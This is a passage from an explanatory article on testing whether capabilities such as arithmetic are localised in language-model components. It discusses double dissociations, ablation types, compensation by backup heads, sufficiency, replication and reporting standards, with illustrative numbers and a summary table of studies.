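
Suppose the gap is 4 for translation and 1 for sums, so the intact model scores 98% on translation and 73% on sums. If general damage reduces both gaps by 2, translation drops to 88% and sums to 27%. Translation loses 10 points and sums lose 46, even though the damage to the underlying ability was the same.

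If damaging a model hurts its performance on one task more than another, the first task may just be harder. Choosing tasks on which the undamaged model scores similarly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because damage can still affect two tasks with the same score differently. It is better to include easy and hard versions of both tasks. If the damaged model fails the easiest sums but can still do the hardest translations, difficulty is no longer a plausible explanation.

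### What a double dissociation proves

To get a double dissociation, the researcher would repeat the search using single-word translation and remove the heads it finds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this lowers the translation score by 40 points and the arithmetic score by 8, beyond the loss from removing random heads. General fragility usually can't explain both results.

Two abilities can look separable even when they rely on the same part, if the two removals differ in severity. Suppose that as more of the part is removed, accuracy on sums drops early and then levels off, because the model can still do the easiest ones, while translation holds up for a while and then collapses. A mild removal would then hurt sums more, and a severe one could hurt translation more.

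| | Sums | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Mild damage to the shared part | 50% | 85% |
| Severe damage to the shared part | 40% | 10% |

Mild damage harms sums more than translation, and severe damage harms translation more than sums. This meets the usual definition of a double dissociation, even though there is only one part. *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, discusses this kind of problem. Comparing the two removals on each task, as well as the two tasks after each removal, avoids it. Here the severe damage is worse for both tasks, so the results aren't evidence of two parts. In the example with five heads, removing each set harms its own capability more than removing the other set does.

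Even a double dissociation that passes this check doesn't prove that the network has a module for each ability. Shallice pointed out that systems without modules can produce double dissociations too. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found are an example. Removing those for results between 150 and 180 should harm one batch of sums, and removing those for results between 300 and 330 should harm another, even though both batches rely on the same capability, addition.

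Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a small neural network that reads words through their meanings to show that a double dissociation can occur without separate modules. Damaging the connections from spelling to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severely damaging a second group of connections, which correct an approximate meaning, had the opposite effect. No part of the network was reserved for either kind of word, but concrete words had richer meanings and so benefited more from the correction. The same amount of damage in the same place could also have quite different effects from one trial to the next, which is another reason to distrust a result from a single removal.

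Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a similar test on a machine that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they removed single transistors from a simulated chip and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 kept every game from starting. But some transistors were needed for only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and one game happens to depend on a particular transistor when the others don't.

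The two best-supported maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B may only fetch the numbers in a sum. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues had already found both heads. L16H21 tends to attend to the first number and L15H13 to the second, which fits this idea. Barez and colleagues note that finding which part of a network a behaviour depends on doesn't explain how the network produces it. For that, researchers need to trace the computation in more detail.

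A double dissociation shows that two abilities depend on different parts to different degrees. To show more than that, a researcher has to say what operation each part performs and predict its effect on untested tasks.

### What to put in the part's place

Removing a head means replacing its output with something, and the choice affects what the result means. Hanna and colleagues describe three options. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zero, *mean ablation* replaces it with an average over some set of texts, and *resampled ablation* replaces it with the output from another text. (Resampled ablation is activation patching used to remove information.)

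Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, and the variation around 5 carries information about the sum. Zero ablation removes that information, but it also removes the constant 5, which later layers may rely on, so either loss could explain a failure. Mean ablation keeps the 5, but for other neurons the mean may be a value that never occurs. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of all texts and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 5. Resampling gives each neuron a value it does take, although the combination with the rest of the network may still be new.

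The source of the replacement matters just as much. A replacement from another sum removes information about which numbers the model is adding but keeps the information that the prompt is a sum. A replacement from a translation prompt removes both. The first is better for finding parts that carry particular numbers, and the second for finding parts that recognise or start arithmetic. The same difference applies when the replacement is a mean, depending on whether the researcher averages over sums or ordinary text.

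No type of ablation is right for every purpose. If zero ablation lowers performance a lot and the other two don't, the part probably supplies a constant that the network needs, and there is only weak evidence that it does arithmetic. If all three lower performance by a similar amount, the result doesn't depend on the kind of replacement.

### When other parts take over

Removing a component can also leave performance intact even when that component normally contributes a lot, because other components may compensate for the loss, as Rushing and Nanda found. This requires no learning, since the weights stay the same.

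A researcher can measure the compensation by running the removal test twice. The first run holds every later component at its activity from the intact model. The second is an ordinary removal, in which those components respond freely. If accuracy falls by 40 points in the first run and 15 in the second, the later components made up for 25 points.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) searches for neurons that can substitute for each other. It starts with the neurons that a localisation method has linked to a fact and suppresses them one at a time. It then takes the neurons whose suppression had little effect and suppresses them in pairs. If suppressing both neurons makes the right answer much less likely, the pair counts as "degenerate", meaning that either neuron can support the answer without the other.

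The search stays manageable because it covers only components already on the list. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million sets of three. However, the list may miss a backup that does little until something else fails. Repeating the search in the damaged model is a way to find such backups with less computation than testing every combination. If removing newly found heads lowers arithmetic performance further, some of them may have been compensating for the first ones.

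Compensation can also make a shared part look selective. Suppose some heads contribute equally to arithmetic and translation, but only translation has backups. Removing those heads would harm only arithmetic, so they would get a high selectivity score even though they serve both tasks.

### Sufficiency and retraining

Removing components can also miss part of the mechanism. If arithmetic takes ten steps, breaking one is enough to ruin it, so the experiment may miss the other nine. Hanna and colleagues give this as a reason to also test sufficiency, meaning whether the components found are enough to produce the capability. Their faithfulness measure is one such test, and the heads in Bair and colleagues' study failed a stricter test of the same kind.

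The same eight kinds of test work for sufficiency. The part alone should keep most of the model's performance on held-out arithmetic tests and little of its performance on translation. If it keeps both, it probably contains general machinery that any task needs. Another way to test sufficiency is to transfer the part into a model that doesn't already have the ability.

The researcher can also leave the five heads switched off and briefly retrain the rest of the network on a few hundred plain sums. If accuracy on plain sums returns, the next step is to test word problems, which the model hasn't practised. If accuracy on those recovers too, the training has probably restored access to something that both tasks use. If only the plain sums recover, the model may have learnt a new way of doing them. Fast recovery would suggest that most of what the model uses for arithmetic survived the removal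 of the heads. Judging the speed requires a baseline, such as the number of examples the intact model needs to learn a new operation of similar difficulty.

### Doing it again

A repeat test is much easier to pass when it uses the same datasets. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) presents a method for finding weights that matter for maths but not for a second, non-mathematical dataset. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the method picked roughly 95% of the same weights from two random samples of 100 or more examples, so sampling noise isn't the main explanation for which weights it picks. But both samples came from the same pair of datasets, like the halves of GSM8K that Huang and colleagues compared. If the method picks some weights because of the instructions in the maths dataset, it will pick them both times.

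Changing the method is a harder test. Bair and colleagues identified the heads that do the most damage when removed one at a time, then checked how many of them their regression also found. It found a third of the top five with 100 evaluations and just over half with 300. They argue that only two heads matter much, so the others are bound to vary. That is reasonable, but the regression found only half of the top two with 100 evaluations and two thirds with 300.

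Researchers also need to know how much overlap to expect. Zhang and colleagues compare the directions that two tasks use with random directions, and Hanna and colleagues compare circuits with randomly drawn connections. Real tasks easily overlap more than these random choices do, because they share a great deal that random choices don't. The overlap between two searches for the same task gives a better upper limit, and the overlap between clearly unrelated tasks shows how much comes from general machinery.

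When researchers repeat the test on another model, the pattern of failures should recur, but the heads will be different, and Xu found that even their type may change. If removing five heads from one model and eight from another harms both arithmetic tasks in both formats but not translation, the two models are organised similarly, wherever the heads are.

### Describing the network in a second way

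A capability that fails the test when the units are neurons or attention heads may still pass when the units are directions in the network's activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the standard of double dissociation to subspaces, which are sets of these directions. It counts a division of the network as modular if removing one subspace impairs one computation but spares a second, and removing another subspace does the reverse.

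As with any other part, the researcher should choose the directions using only plain sums in free text, then test them on multiple-choice word problems. The researcher should compare the effect of removing these directions with the effect of removing random subspaces of the same size that contain about the same amount of activity.

If tests on attention heads and tests on directions give the same result, that result is less likely to depend on how we chose to describe the model. If only directions pass the test, a developer can't remove the capability cleanly by switching off heads.

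### What to report

Two studies can both claim to have "localised arithmetic" and mean quite different things. A reader can compare them only if each one states:

- the target, including the tasks and the range of questions that stand for it;
- the sense of "localised" (representational, causal or editable);
- the units, such as heads, neurons or directions;
- the number of units allowed, and how the researchers counted them;
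- the procedure, including the search method, what replaced the missing part, the score and the comparison sets.

In the invented example, the claim would be roughly that replacing the output of five of a model's 1,024 heads with zero lowers its score on held-out arithmetic, in two tasks and two formats, by 50 points more than doing the same to random heads from the same layers. On translation, the drop is 5 points larger than with random heads. This claims less than "the model has an arithmetic module", but another researcher could check it.

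The table applies the main checks to six studies. "Open" means that the published results don't settle the matter.

| Study | Holds on a second task or format | Spares other capabilities | Beats random parts | Part is sufficient | Same parts found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Open for erasure | No | Yes, on two of three datasets | Open | Yes, in halves of one dataset |
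| Bair and colleagues | Yes for maths, in two of three Llama models | Partly | Yes for maths | No | Two maths heads |
| Hanna and colleagues | Weakly, for grammar | Open | Yes, in overlap | Yes, for its own task | Open |
| Fu and colleagues | Open | On average | Open | Open | Open |
| Xu | Open | Open | In most cases | Open | Not across models |
| *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* | Yes, in three formats | Open | Yes | Yes, within late layers | Open |

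Filling in the column on other capabilities wouldn't take much computing. Testing two located sets, each with 99 random sets, on eight kinds of test takes 1,600 evaluations. Using all three kinds of ablation raises that to 4,800, fewer than the 5,120 that a greedy search for five heads needs in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the work is writing tests that differ in only one respect at a time.
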